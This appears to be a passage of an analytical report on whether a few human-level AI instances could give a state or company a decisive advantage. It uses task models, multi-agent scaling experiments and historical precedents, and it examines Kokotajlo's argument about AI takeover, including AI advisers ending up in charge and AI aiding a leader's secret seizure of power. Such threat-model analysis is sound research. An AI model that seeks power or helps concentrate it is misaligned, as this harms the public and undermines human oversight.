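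This report's calculation also works for the much larger penalties that would make human-level AI scarce. A 10,000-fold penalty would cut Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers to 700. The expected best of 7 million attempts is about 5.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 3.1 for 700. If using 10,000 times as much compute on each attempt raises average quality by more than 2.1 standard deviations, the expected best of the 700 attempts is better than that of the 7 million.

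Letting one agent work for longer doesn't look promising. On a machine-learning task in Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents scored 52.0 points on average after six hours and 52.7 after twelve, with a standard deviation of 11.8. Teams of ten agents that shared notes averaged 79.0, which is 2.3 standard deviations higher, for ten times the cost. Across all 12 tasks, the improvement ranged from 0.5 to 4.4 standard deviations. So it seems quite possible to buy 2.1 standard deviations on at least some tasks, if the "instance" is a small team.

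Extra attempts are also less useful when nobody can recognise the best one. Developers can test competing sonar designs on old recordings, but nobody can fight a war ten thousand times to find the best plan. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) reviews research finding that extra inference compute raises scores consistently only where some checking method can choose among the attempts. In the extreme case, a staff that can't tell its best plan from the rest gets an average plan, however many it writes. It can then improve its results only by raising the average quality of its plans, which favours a few better planners over many worse ones. The difficulty of judging plans also means that the AI's owner might not know that its plan was the better one.

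The result depends on the convenient assumption of a normal distribution. If a few attempts are enormously better than all the others, as people often believe about scientific ideas, making many attempts is worth more than the table suggests.

### Tasks that need one success

Some tasks are pass or fail, and one success is enough. A codebreaking agency needs one working attack on a cipher and doesn't care how many of its people failed. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

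1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is about 1% in ten tries and 63% in 1,000. For ten instances to match 1,000 people, each would need a 9.5% chance of success, almost 100 times a person's.

The chance that an attempt succeeds, p, can be zero for everyone on the existing staff. If the solution requires a combination of fields that none of them knows, a thousand more tries by the same people won't find it. An AI instance with a broad enough education might have a chance, and then even one instance is worth more than any number of extra staff with the same knowledge.

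The formula also assumes that the tries are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model lacks the necessary idea, and that otherwise each try succeeds with probability 0.002. The average chance per try is still 0.001. Ten tries still give about a 1% chance of success, but 1,000 tries give 43% instead of 63%. Shared blind spots therefore hurt an owner with many copies much more than an owner with few.

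### Weakest-link tasks

A weakest-link task fails if any step is done badly. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on such tasks, naming it after the O-rings, the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In his model, the value of the product depends on the workers' quality levels multiplied together, so a firm can't replace one very good worker with several mediocre ones.

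If an operation has 50 steps and people carry out each one correctly 95% of the time, independently, the whole operation succeeds 0.95⁵⁰ of the time, or 7.7%. Hiring ten times as many equally skilled people doesn't change that figure if each step still depends on one person's work. If a reviewer checks every step in advance and catches four out of five mistakes, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole operation 61%. Reviewing 50 steps is a small job, so this is one of the better cases for a few AI instances.

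This argument is weaker than the figures suggest, because competent organisations already review their plans. A few AI instances would help only by catching mistakes that the existing reviewers would miss, perhaps because those mistakes fall between two specialities. The instances also can't do much about physical failures, such as an engine that won't start.

### Lanchester's square law

Fighting is different again, because each side's losses reduce its ability to inflict losses. During the First World War, M. Osipov in Russia and Frederick Lanchester in Britain independently worked out equations for it. Suppose Red has A soldiers who each disable α enemies per minute, and Blue has B soldiers who each disable β per minute. Then

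dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the battle. Red therefore wins if αA² is larger than βB². Strength rises with the square of numbers but only in proportion to quality, so a side outnumbered ten to one needs soldiers a hundred times as effective to break even.

Having more soldiers helps in two ways, because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to get through. If 1,000 soldiers fight 100 of equal quality, the larger force destroys the smaller one and loses about five soldiers, leaving √(1,000² − 100²) ≈ 995.

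The law assumes that everyone uses aimed fire, that every soldier can reach the enemy, that losses build up gradually, and that no reinforcements arrive. In a fight with spears, where each soldier can face only one opponent, strength rises only in proportion to numbers, so ten times the quality is enough to offset a tenfold disadvantage in numbers. The same is true of artillery that fires blindly into an area. Some modern analysts compromise with an exponent of 1.5, which means the smaller side needs about 32 times the quality. The law doesn't cover nuclear weapons or a surprise attack that destroys the other side before it can fire.

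It is also a poor guide to who wins real battles. Robert Helmbold analysed centuries of battle data and found that the ratio of the two forces did not reliably predict victory. But the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz concluded from the battles of his own time that even the most talented general would find it very hard to beat an enemy with twice the numbers. European armies then had similar weapons and training, so a talented general had few other advantages to use.

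A few AI instances would not increase A, the number of soldiers, but they could raise α, the effectiveness of each soldier, for example by finding a better way to aim or share targets. Doubling α is equivalent to having √2 times as many soldiers, or about 41% more. For an army of 100,000, that is about 41,000 extra soldiers.

Planners can also exploit the squaring. A force of 100 loses an open fight against 140 equally good soldiers. But if it can fight the 140 as two separate groups of 70, one after the other, it beats the first with about 71 soldiers left and the second with about 14 left. Arranging this takes a few clever people rather than 40 more soldiers, but the enemy's own clever people will be trying to prevent it.

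### Results that need finding only once

The aiming improvement is so valuable because the whole army can use it. A reusable result, such as a proof, a design or software, is one that somebody finds once and can then use any number of times. Reusable results are the best reason to think that a few instances could matter, because the number of thinkers doesn't limit the size of the effect.

Suppose an instance costs $1 million an hour and spends 100 hours finding a software change that makes missiles more accurate. That work costs $100 million, or $10,000 per missile across 10,000 missiles, and applying the change to another 10,000 adds no AI cost. If an instance had to guide each missile for an hour instead, guiding the first 10,000 would cost $10 billion, and a few instances could guide only a few missiles at a time.

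Some additive tasks can be turned into searches for a reusable result. Ten instances translating intercepted messages would add 0.1% to the output of 10,000 translators, but if they instead wrote a program that doubled every translator's speed, they would add 100%.

Some research results are expensive to produce but free to reuse. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, would have cost an ordinary customer several million dollars. The run took four days, and mathematicians can use the result forever. However, OpenAI used thousands of agents, so the example is better evidence of the value of a reusable result than of what a few instances can do.

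Reusability multiplies the value of being better than everyone else, but it doesn't make a few instances better. Large staffs produce reusable results too, so if the instances are no better than a rival's 10,000 experts, those experts will probably find the aiming improvement first, or have found it years ago.

Even then, using the result may take a lot of labour. An owner can copy software almost instantly, but a new vaccine needs factories and a war plan needs an army. If a weapon takes two years to design and eight to test, build and deploy, perfect instant design would shorten the programme only from ten years to eight. AI might also speed up the other eight years, but much of that work is additive and physical.

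Rivals can also reuse a result if they steal it or work it out from seeing it used. But if a result works against only one target, such as one general's password, its owner has to start again for the next target.

### What happened when researchers added agents

The formulas assume that workers are independent or that their outputs can simply be added together. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested how performance changes as the number of AI agents grows. Nearly all of these experiments had many agents work on a single hard task, so they measure how well more agents can substitute for better ones on such tasks.

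The largest was at Microsoft. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, gave teams of GPT-5.6-sol agents six hours to rebuild large pieces of software from scratch, without internet access. The score was the share of tests that the rebuilt program passed, averaged over five programs:

| Agents | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% |
| 8 | 20.7% |
| 32 | 26.5% |
| 128 | 28.8% |

Zhan and colleagues used up to 1,024 agents on one of the programs, the document converter pandoc. Going from one agent to 128 raised the score by about half, from 33.9% to 50.9%. A further eightfold increase, to 1,024 agents, added about four points, bringing the score to 55.1%.

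The extra agents did save time. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, while 32 agents took an hour and eight took an hour and a half. A single agent didn't reach 30% within two hours. In a crisis, that speed might matter more than the final score.

Gains from independent attempts level off even faster. In Wang and colleagues' 12 tasks, which ranged from formal proofs to finding ways to attack a browser, 50 agents working separately achieved 81 to 100% of the improvement that 100 achieved. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel scored 21% higher than one on a programming-contest problem and no higher on a machine-learning problem. On the contest problem, the second half of the four agents' budget improved the result by only 1.2%.

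Much of the loss in teams comes from coordination. If everyone talks to everyone, a team of n has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for eight agents and 499,500 for a thousand. Zarov and colleagues found that coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. Their organisations' code output grew as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists, so doubling the specialists produced about a third more code. On open-ended tasks, where many approaches could work, the exponent was 0.66. Lines of code are a crude measure of useful work, and leaving the chief executive out of N makes the returns look worse than they are.

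If the exponent of 0.41 held for very large groups, 10,000 workers would produce only 17 times as much as ten. That would favour the owner of a few instances, but data that stop at eight workers are a poor basis for estimating the output of 10,000. Zarov and colleagues also found that their agents organised themselves into hierarchies, as human armies and companies do to grow large. As a group grows, the share of time spent on coordination keeps rising if all its members talk to each other, but levels off in a hierarchy.

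Several other experiments found a best team size, beyond which more agents were wasteful or harmful:

- Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tried 1 to 32 agents on building web applications. The number of tokens per agent was lowest at around eight and then rose. They connect this to Fred Brooks's old observation that adding people to a software project can slow it down, although they measured cost here and not quality.
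- Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had one to eight agents discuss exam questions in turn. With the larger of their Qwen models, accuracy on abstract algebra was 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. These were old models by the standards of 2026.
- *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled a group from 10 to 20 agents that had to handle one another's requests. Most models completed more tasks in total, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2%.
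- Wang and colleagues let up to 100 agents work as one team on four tasks, and on all four the score dropped between 64 and 100 agents. Ten separate teams of ten beat the single team of 100 by 8 to 30%.

Kim and colleagues found that the kind of task mattered more than the number of agents. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving single agents and teams the same total compute. On financial analysis, where agents can study different parts of a company separately, the best team structure scored 80.8% higher than one agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every team structure did 39 to 70% worse than one agent. Across all tests, the average effect of using a team was about zero.

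Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the problems alone. A human-level instance would solve more than that on most ordinary professional work, but war planning and codebreaking may well be hard enough that it would solve less.

### Few expensive agents or many cheap ones

An owner with a fixed amount of compute can give it all to a few instances or spread it over many. Zarov and colleagues compared their eight-specialist organisations with a single agent that could write the same total number of tokens. The single agent recovered about four fifths of the organisations' gain but took about three times as long, so the main benefit of the organisations was speed. This is fairly encouraging for the idea of using a few instances that think hard.

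Wang and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They compared GPT-5.6-sol, a frontier model, with teams of a much smaller and cheaper model, Qwen3.8-27B, at equal cost. The cheap teams won on four of eight tasks, including turning the proof of Carleson's theorem, a difficult result in analysis, into a form that a computer can check. One frontier agent beat one cheap team, but five frontier agents cost as much as eight cheap teams, and the best result from those eight teams scored 52.0, against 47.9 for the frontier agents.

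The frontier model's scores were high and varied little from run to run, so running it again added little. If a task is within the reach of a model like that, a rival running a thousand copies on the same problem would have only a small advantage over an owner running ten.

On harder tasks, however, where a single agent rarely succeeds, many agents building on each other's work can reach results that no separate attempt does. On the Carleson proof, the best of 100 small agents working alone scored 19.0, while the best of ten teams of ten scored 54.8. If the discovery that would give a decisive advantage is as hard for a human-level instance as the Carleson proof was for these small agents, a handful of instances probably won't make it.

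These experiments don't cover a major use of mass deployment, which is doing many separate jobs at once. A million instances would mostly work on different jobs that don't require them to communicate, so their output would add up almost perfectly. Returns diminish when all the instances work on one problem. This strengthens the case for using a few instances as a research team or planning staff, but not for using them to replace an economy.

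The table applies this to ten instances owned by a state that already has 10,000 experts.

| Kind of task | Example | What ten more ordinary professionals add | When ten instances could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Translating intercepted messages | 0.1% more output | Almost never, unless they build a tool for all the other workers |
| Best-attempt | Designing a sonar filter | A 0.1% chance of producing the winning design | If their average attempt is at least 2.3 standard deviations better |
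| One success needed | Breaking a cipher | 0.1% more tries | If they know a combination of things that nobody on the staff knows |
| Weakest-link | An operation with 50 dependent steps | Nothing, if they leave the worst steps as they are | If the worst steps are mental work and existing reviewers miss the mistakes |
| Gradual attrition in battle | An exchange of aimed fire | 0.2% more strength, if all 10,000 are soldiers | If they make the whole existing force more effective |
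| Finding a reusable result | Software that makes every missile more accurate | A slightly better chance of finding it | If they find what rivals missed and the owner already has the means to use it |

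## What small elite groups have achieved in history

A few AI instances would be most useful if they made a much larger force more effective, as small groups of people have done many times. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three extreme cases to argue that an AI could take over the world from a small base.

Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecasts, was arguing against a view he attributes to Katja Grace, the founder of the research group AI Impacts, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. As he summarizes it, an entity needs more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. It must either start out very powerful, as China or the United States would, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. A few human-level instances meet neither condition, because they are a tiny fraction of the world's talent and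 can't multiply while chips are scarce.

Kokotajlo's essay is about an AI that seizes power for itself, and he expected such an AI to be better than people at some things. But the conquerors in his examples had only human abilities, so the examples are at least as relevant to human-level AI.

### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, aiming to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. Its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Cortés gathered local allies on the way, entered the city as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him for leading an illegal expedition, he defeated it and absorbed the survivors. The city then rebelled, and in mid-1520 the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses. They took refuge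 with the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, and started a general uprising. For the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs.

Francisco Pizarro arrived in the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just won a civil war against his brother. Pizarro promised to come in peace, ambushed the emperor's escort of several thousand men, and took him prisoner. For months he gave orders through Atahualpa, then killed him and took the capital, Cuzco, in alliance with some of the Inca generals. A puppet emperor, Manco Inca, later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but couldn't retake Cuzco. The Spanish did not gain complete control until 1572.

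Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. In 1506 he helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, which carried most of the world's trade. His enemies also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo writes that Afonso had completed the plan by 1513, which overstates what he had achieved by then. *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (Roger Lee de Jesus, 2021) dates the capture of Goa to 1510, Malacca to 1511 and Hormuz to 1515. The attack on Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, failed in 1513.

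### Kokotajlo's explanation

Technology is part of the explanation. Steel armour, horses and guns were new to the Americas, and Portuguese ships, armour and cannons were somewhat better than their rivals'. But Kokotajlo doubts that this was enough. He thinks that if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left, they probably would not have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did.

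He guesses that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience with this kind of conquest. The Portuguese had spent decades seizing ports and building forts around Africa. Pizarro could learn from Cortés's example, while the Incas had apparently never heard of it. If they had, they might not have let him near their emperor.

This makes it hard to apply the argument to a few human-level instances. An instance may have read every history of conquest, but so have people at the military staff colleges of its owner's rivals. Kokotajlo recognises that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, and suggests that an advantage in intelligence might substitute for it. A human-level system doesn't have that advantage over a skilled human opponent, except perhaps in breadth.

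In a talk a few months later, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as mainly a diplomatic process. The conqueror persuades people to obey, partly by beating rivals in battle and partly by looking like the ruler everyone else is about to obey. The conqueror doesn't need to beat all the rivals at once, since each victory brings allies for the next battle. A force of 500 fighters has to double only about eight times to reach 100,000.

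In the discussion after the talk, a reader compared this process to an epidemic. A force that gains more strength from each victory than it loses keeps growing until it runs out of people to recruit, while one that gains less shrinks, so even a small advantage can have an enormous result. Another reader asked why, in that case, no empire has ever covered the whole world. Kokotajlo answered that communication and loyalty become harder to maintain as an empire grows.

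If this model is right, the view that Kokotajlo attributes to Grace and Christiano is wrong about how much power a conqueror needs at the start, but less wrong about how much he needs by the end. By the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés's side was probably about as large as the Aztecs', as Lanchester's law would predict. He needed power comparable to his enemy's by then, but he didn't need to have any of it when he landed.

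### Disease and civil war

Kokotajlo attributed little of the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and Incas to disease, and readers objected almost immediately. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520, and an epidemic had weakened the Inca empire before Pizarro arrived. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued that when a society loses most of its people, it has fewer soldiers, its chain of command collapses, and the survivors may not know whom to obey.

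Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had reduced the empires' strength by 90%, a conqueror who had seemed to beat an enemy 10,000 times his size would still have beaten one 1,000 times his size. He added that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies and arrived after Cortés had ruled through the captive emperor for months, and that Afonso had no help from disease.

He nevertheless added a caveat limiting the essay's conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". He later read three history books and withdrew the caveat, saying his original claims had been correct.

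The caveat seems right, and withdrawing it seems like a mistake. One of the histories Kokotajlo read that year was written by William Prescott in the 1840s. Prescott's story of a few brave Europeans defeating an empire is the one that recent historians have worked hardest to correct. J. C. Sharman's *Gunboat Diplomacy* finds that Europeans had no general military superiority on land over Asian or African opponents until the late 1700s. It treats Mesoamerica as different, but adds that disease greatly helped the Spanish there. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* also lists disease as one of the main reasons for European expansion in the Americas.

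Pizarro also benefited from the Inca civil war. Kokotajlo is right that civil wars are common in history, so a patient conqueror will eventually find one to exploit. But the owner of a few AI instances would need to find a civil war in each of its main rivals before those rivals built similar systems.

### The role of Indigenous allies

Historians also dispute that the conquerors were a small group of Spaniards, which is a more fundamental objection than disease. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight books on the conquests and argues that for most of five centuries scholars asked the misleading question of how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. One of those books, Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (first published in 2003), calls it a myth that the conquest was the work of a small band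 of adventurers led by great men. A significant number of the conquerors were Black Africans, and many more were Indigenous. Restall has since criticised his own phrase "native allies", because it was often the local leaders who formed the alliances with the Spaniards.

Stefan Rinke, another historian Dyck reviews, sees the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among Mesoamerican peoples. The Totonacs and the Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards to advance their own political goals.

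Spaniards made up 0.5% to 1.2% of their own side in the final assault, which fits this account. After the city fell, tens of thousands of the defeated Aztecs joined Cortés in further conquests, according to the textbook *Ways of the World with Sources*.

Kokotajlo can accept most of this, since recruiting allies is central to his model. In the discussion of his talk, he said that local allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. It is less clear how far the Spaniards were directing those allies. In 1521 the Tlaxcalans could reasonably have thought that they were using a few hundred well-armed foreigners to destroy an old enemy. The Spaniards did end up in control, after breaking the treaties they had signed, but that took longer and depended on a stream of new settlers and officials. Another of the myths Restall lists is that the conquest was completed quickly. In Guatemala, the Kaqchikel Maya fought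 alongside the Spaniards against their neighbours and then rose against them twice.

One version of the argument fits a few human-level instances quite well. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict between humans and "humans-with-AI-advisers", which the second group wins, though the advisers end up in charge. Good advisers could help an owner find discontented groups, judge what each would accept, and avoid making promises the owner couldn't keep. But the allies would have plans of their own, as the Tlaxcalans did. Kokotajlo also points out that Cortés and Pizarro may have got their first audiences only because they claimed to represent a powerful state. An owner with excellent advice but no standing might not get an audience at all.

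### Ports instead of empires

Afonso's case matters to the argument because neither plague nor civil war explains his success, but it is the weakest of the three as an example of conquest. He wanted ports rather than an empire, and according to the textbook excerpt *A Portuguese Empire of Commerce*, the Portuguese took nearly all their main bases from small and weak states.

The Portuguese were much stronger at sea than on land. Sharman attributes the Europeans' repeated naval victories in Asia to cannons that could sink ships, hulls sturdy enough to survive the smaller Asian guns, and rigging that let them sail closer to the wind. But he thinks they won control of the seas largely because the great Asian powers didn't contest it. Those powers drew their wealth from land and cared little about the ocean. The Mughal emperors found it cheaper to bribe the Europeans than to build a navy against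 them, and a ruler of Gujarat dismissed wars at sea as "merchants' affairs". Even so, the Portuguese had too few ships to fully enforce their demand that every trading vessel buy a pass from them.

The Portuguese lead was also short. De Jesus finds some military superiority in the first two decades of the sixteenth century and much less from the 1520s onwards. In 1522 a Chinese fleet defeated a Portuguese one, using guns copied from captured Portuguese pieces. In 1546 an official complained that the kingdoms around Cochin had more than 130 smuggled cannons bearing the Portuguese royal arms. In the 1540s an army from Gujarat could match the Portuguese as soon as the Portuguese moved away from their ships.

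The famous odds may also be exaggerated. Some Portuguese chroniclers wrote that about 100 of their soldiers held Cochin against 80,000 men in 1504. De Jesus accepts a more critical estimate of at most 5,000 attackers against about 130 Portuguese, who also had the help of Cochin's small army. Holding Cochin at odds of less than 40 to one, instead of 800 to one, is still impressive.

De Jesus considers a comparison between Portuguese Asia and Spanish America "of little value" because the circumstances were so different. If he is right, Kokotajlo has two cases in which disease helped and one of a different kind, instead of three examples of the same pattern. *Myths of military revolution*, a peer-reviewed article, attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local support and, above all, to Europeans' deference to powerful non-European states.

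The owner of a few AI instances can't expect to win anything important by default. Governments today closely watch any technology that might threaten their armies, and they can copy software much faster than the kingdoms around Cochin could acquire cannons.

### Did Kokotajlo only pick the winners?

Kokotajlo argues that three such successes from the same small region within about thirty years are too many to explain by luck, even though a few of history's many conquerors will have beaten terrible odds by chance. He also predicted that he would find a third case, then went looking and found Afonso, whom he hadn't heard of, which is a modest forecasting success. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so there were no other great American empires that the Spanish tried and failed to conquer.

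Other expeditions failed, however. When someone asked about them after the talk, Kokotajlo estimated that six to twelve had wandered around the Americas, found little, and starved or died in some other way. Pizarro and Cortés nearly did the same. Experience and steel weapons were not enough for Pedro de Alvarado, who had been one of Cortés's captains in Mexico. In 1534 he led an expedition to the northern Inca empire, lost many of his people crossing the snowbound Andes, and found that a rival Spaniard had already founded Quito.

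The conquests show that small groups sometimes succeed spectacularly, but we can't infer from them how often a group with the same advantages would succeed. An owner would want to know that before risking everything on a few AI instances.

### Codebreaking at Bletchley Park

Wartime codebreaking is a closer parallel to what AI instances would do, since the essential work was mental.

A very small group first broke Enigma, the German military's cipher machine. In December 1932 Marian Rejewski, a mathematician at the Polish Cipher Bureau, worked out the machine's internal wiring with the help of documents a German official had sold to French intelligence. He and two colleagues could then read many German messages for years. A large staff of less able people might never have worked out the wiring.

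At the end of 1938 the Germans gave their operators five rotors to choose from instead of three. This raised the number of ways to arrange three rotors in the machine from 6 (3 × 2 × 1) to 60 (5 × 4 × 3). Rejewski's group worked out the wiring of the new rotors too, but they needed ten times as many of their special machines to search ten times as many arrangements. These would have cost around fifteen times the bureau's annual equipment budget, so the Poles could no longer afford to read most of the messages, even though they understood the cipher. In July 1939 they gave what they knew to Britain and France.

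Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman designed the British bombe, a machine that tested possible Enigma settings, but British codebreaking also relied on thousands of other people. The government's codebreaking organisation grew from roughly 200 people when it moved to Bletchley Park in 1939 to nearly 10,000, including those at its outstations, by January 1945. By the end of the war Britain had more than 200 bombes, and nearly 2,000 people operated and maintained them. Other staff decoded, translated and indexed messages, and thousands more people at listening stations wrote down the radio signals.

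In October 1941 Turing, Welchman and two other senior codebreakers wrote directly to Winston Churchill to ask for help. Their work on naval Enigma was at least twelve hours late every day because the punched-card section had stopped its night shifts. The section needed about twenty untrained clerks to restart the night shifts, and the codebreakers did not ask for more mathematicians. Churchill ordered his staff to give them everything they wanted.

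A few top-expert instances could plausibly do the work of Rejewski or Turing. Ordinary software would now do many of the clerks' and typists' jobs, so a modern owner would need fewer helpers per thinker than Bletchley did. But present-day ciphers are much harder to break, and the owner would still need access to the messages and enough computing power to use whatever method the instances found.

Even with 10,000 people, Bletchley could lose its advantage overnight. In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic submarines a version of Enigma with a fourth rotor, and for ten months the codebreakers could read almost none of the submarines' messages. They regained access after British sailors took documents from a sinking submarine. Even when the codebreakers could read the messages, other people had to reroute the convoys and attack the submarines. Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley veteran who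 became the official historian of British intelligence, thought that its work had shortened the war by at least two years. If he was right, Bletchley's effect was enormous, but the Allies also had millions of soldiers fighting the war.

### The Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb also began with very small groups. In March 1940 two refugee physicists at Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. The true figure was tens of kilograms, but their memo of a few pages helped persuade the British government that a bomb was possible. In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer and about ten other theorists met at Berkeley and worked through the physics of a weapon. A few excellent AI instances might have done the work of either group.

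At the American project's peak in June 1944, some 84,000 of its 130,000 workers were building things and another 40,000 or so were operating the plants. Turnover was so high that around half a million people worked on it at some point. The spending shows where the difficulty lay:

| Part of the project | Share of about $1.9 billion spent by the end of 1945 |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium separation | 63% |
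| Hanford, plutonium production | 21% |
| Los Alamos, design of the bombs | 4% |
| Everything else | 12% |

The Manhattan Project would have cost almost as much even if the bomb's design had been free. It built plants for three different methods of separating uranium because nobody knew which would work. Better thinkers might have saved money, for example by choosing the best method earlier, but they would still have needed plants to separate the uranium.

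The scientists' theoretical work also depended on plutonium production. Los Alamos originally planned a bomb that would fire one piece of plutonium into another, like a gun. In 1944 its physicists tested plutonium from a reactor at Oak Ridge and found that it gave off so many stray neutrons that the bomb would have fizzled. They had to drop the design and reorganise the laboratory around a much harder one that used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. Earlier samples from particle accelerators hadn't revealed the full size of the problem. More theorists could have worried about it sooner, but they needed reactor-made plutonium to measure it.

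Germany had Werner Heisenberg and other first-rate physicists, but its government decided in 1942 not to attempt an industrial programme, and the physicists never got a reactor working. This seems to be an imperfect natural experiment in having the theorists without the workforce, because historians still disagree about how well the German physicists understood the bomb.

### McRaven's theory of relative superiority

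Small groups sometimes win with almost no larger force present. William McRaven, a US Navy SEAL officer who later oversaw the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, tried to explain how in *Spec Ops* (1995). He studied eight raids between 1940 and 1976, most of which had succeeded. Their success was puzzling because Clausewitz had stressed numbers and argued that defence is the stronger form of war, which implies that a small force attacking a well-defended position should lose.

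McRaven's explanation is relative superiority, a decisive advantage that an attacking force, usually the smaller one, holds over a larger or well-defended enemy. The attackers gain it at a pivotal moment, often within minutes of making contact. They must keep it until they finish the mission, and if they lose it they probably won't regain it. The longer the fight lasts, the more time the defenders have to recover and the more their numbers count, so McRaven's six principles are meant to keep the dangerous period as short as possible. The attackers need a simple plan, which they keep secret, rehearse repeatedly, and carry out with surprise, speed and a clear purpose.

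In May 1940, fewer than 100 German glider troops landed on top of Eben-Emael, a Belgian fort with several hundred defenders. They had rehearsed for months and carried a new type of explosive charge that could pierce armoured gun turrets. Within about twenty minutes they had disabled most of the important guns. But they couldn't make the garrison surrender, and it held out underground until German ground troops arrived in large numbers the next day.

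In 1976, about 100 Israeli commandos flew to Entebbe, Uganda, rescued roughly 100 hostages, and left after about an hour and a half. They didn't have to hold the airport, and they couldn't have held it for long against the Ugandan army.

A few good AI instances could help with much of this. They could look for the pivotal point, simplify the plan and check it for mistakes. Keeping the planning staff small would also help with secrecy. Rehearsing a raid would still take people and equipment. The bigger difficulty is that a decisive strategic advantage has to last, while relative superiority is temporary by design. A raid also achieves it at only one place, whereas a nuclear deterrent is spread over many.

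Pizarro's ambush of Atahualpa fits McRaven's theory very well, although it isn't one of his eight cases. Pizarro's 168 men were superior at the decisive point for one afternoon. Securing Peru then took forty years and the help of Inca generals, local soldiers and Spanish reinforcements.

In each of these cases where a gain lasted, the small group had a larger force to direct or work with. Cortés had the Aztecs' enemies as allies. The codebreakers and physicists worked for governments that were already mobilising whole economies, and the glider troops had an army a day behind them. A state that owned a few AI instances would already have such a force, and the instances might greatly improve it. A company would have to recruit one or take control of someone else's. Atahualpa's subjects followed his orders for several months while he was a prisoner, so whoever captures the leaders of an obedient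 organisation may gain control of the rest with little extra effort.

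## Strategic planning, intelligence analysis and seizures of power

An owner who already has an army could use a few AI instances to decide what to do with it. Advice suits a few very expensive instances better than almost any other work, because a government makes only a few decisions a year that could determine its survival. It therefore needs few advisers and can afford to pay a lot for each answer. A 50,000-word war plan is about 67,000 tokens. If the AI wrote a million tokens of reasoning for every token of the plan, the plan would cost about $670,000 at GPT-5's price of $10 per million tokens, which is less than 1% of the price of an F-35 fighter.

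Advice is also easy to hide, at least until someone acts on it, because it requires no factory or test site and only the leader who asked for it has to see it.

### Where better reasoning would help

An intelligence analyst works out what a rival has and what it intends, using incomplete and partly false reports. A planner then proposes several courses of action, predicts how the rival would respond to each, and looks for the step most likely to go wrong. A human-level AI could do both jobs by definition. Whether a few more good analysts and planners would change the outcome depends on what limited the existing staff.

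Intelligence failures sometimes come from faulty reasoning. Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, Israeli military intelligence had watched their armies gather and received warnings from well-placed sources. Its senior analysts discounted the evidence because they believed Egypt wouldn't fight until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel. An adviser without that belief might have read the same files correctly. But a junior Israeli officer did, and his superior didn't pass on his reports. An AI that answered directly to the prime minister would at least have avoided having its reports blocked by a superior.

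Intelligence files often don't contain the necessary fact. No analyst can deduce a mobile missile launcher's current location from last week's photographs, or a foreign leader's decision before the leader has made it. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a paper on training language models to forecast, notes that social systems are predictable only up to some unknown limit. Once a staff's forecasts are close to that limit, extra thinking is wasted, however much inference compute the owner buys.

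Military plans also run into what Clausewitz called friction, the many small mishaps (bad weather, late fuel, a misread order) that make real war different from war on paper. A good planner leaves some slack for friction but can't remove it.

An adviser also has to know what the client wants. In Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), a wargame designer writes that sponsors usually reveal the question that matters only after the first meeting, once they trust the designer. A leader secretly planning to seize power might confide in a machine more readily than in a colleague, so the need for trust may limit AI advisers least in the most worrying case.

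### The argument that no strategy is unbeatable

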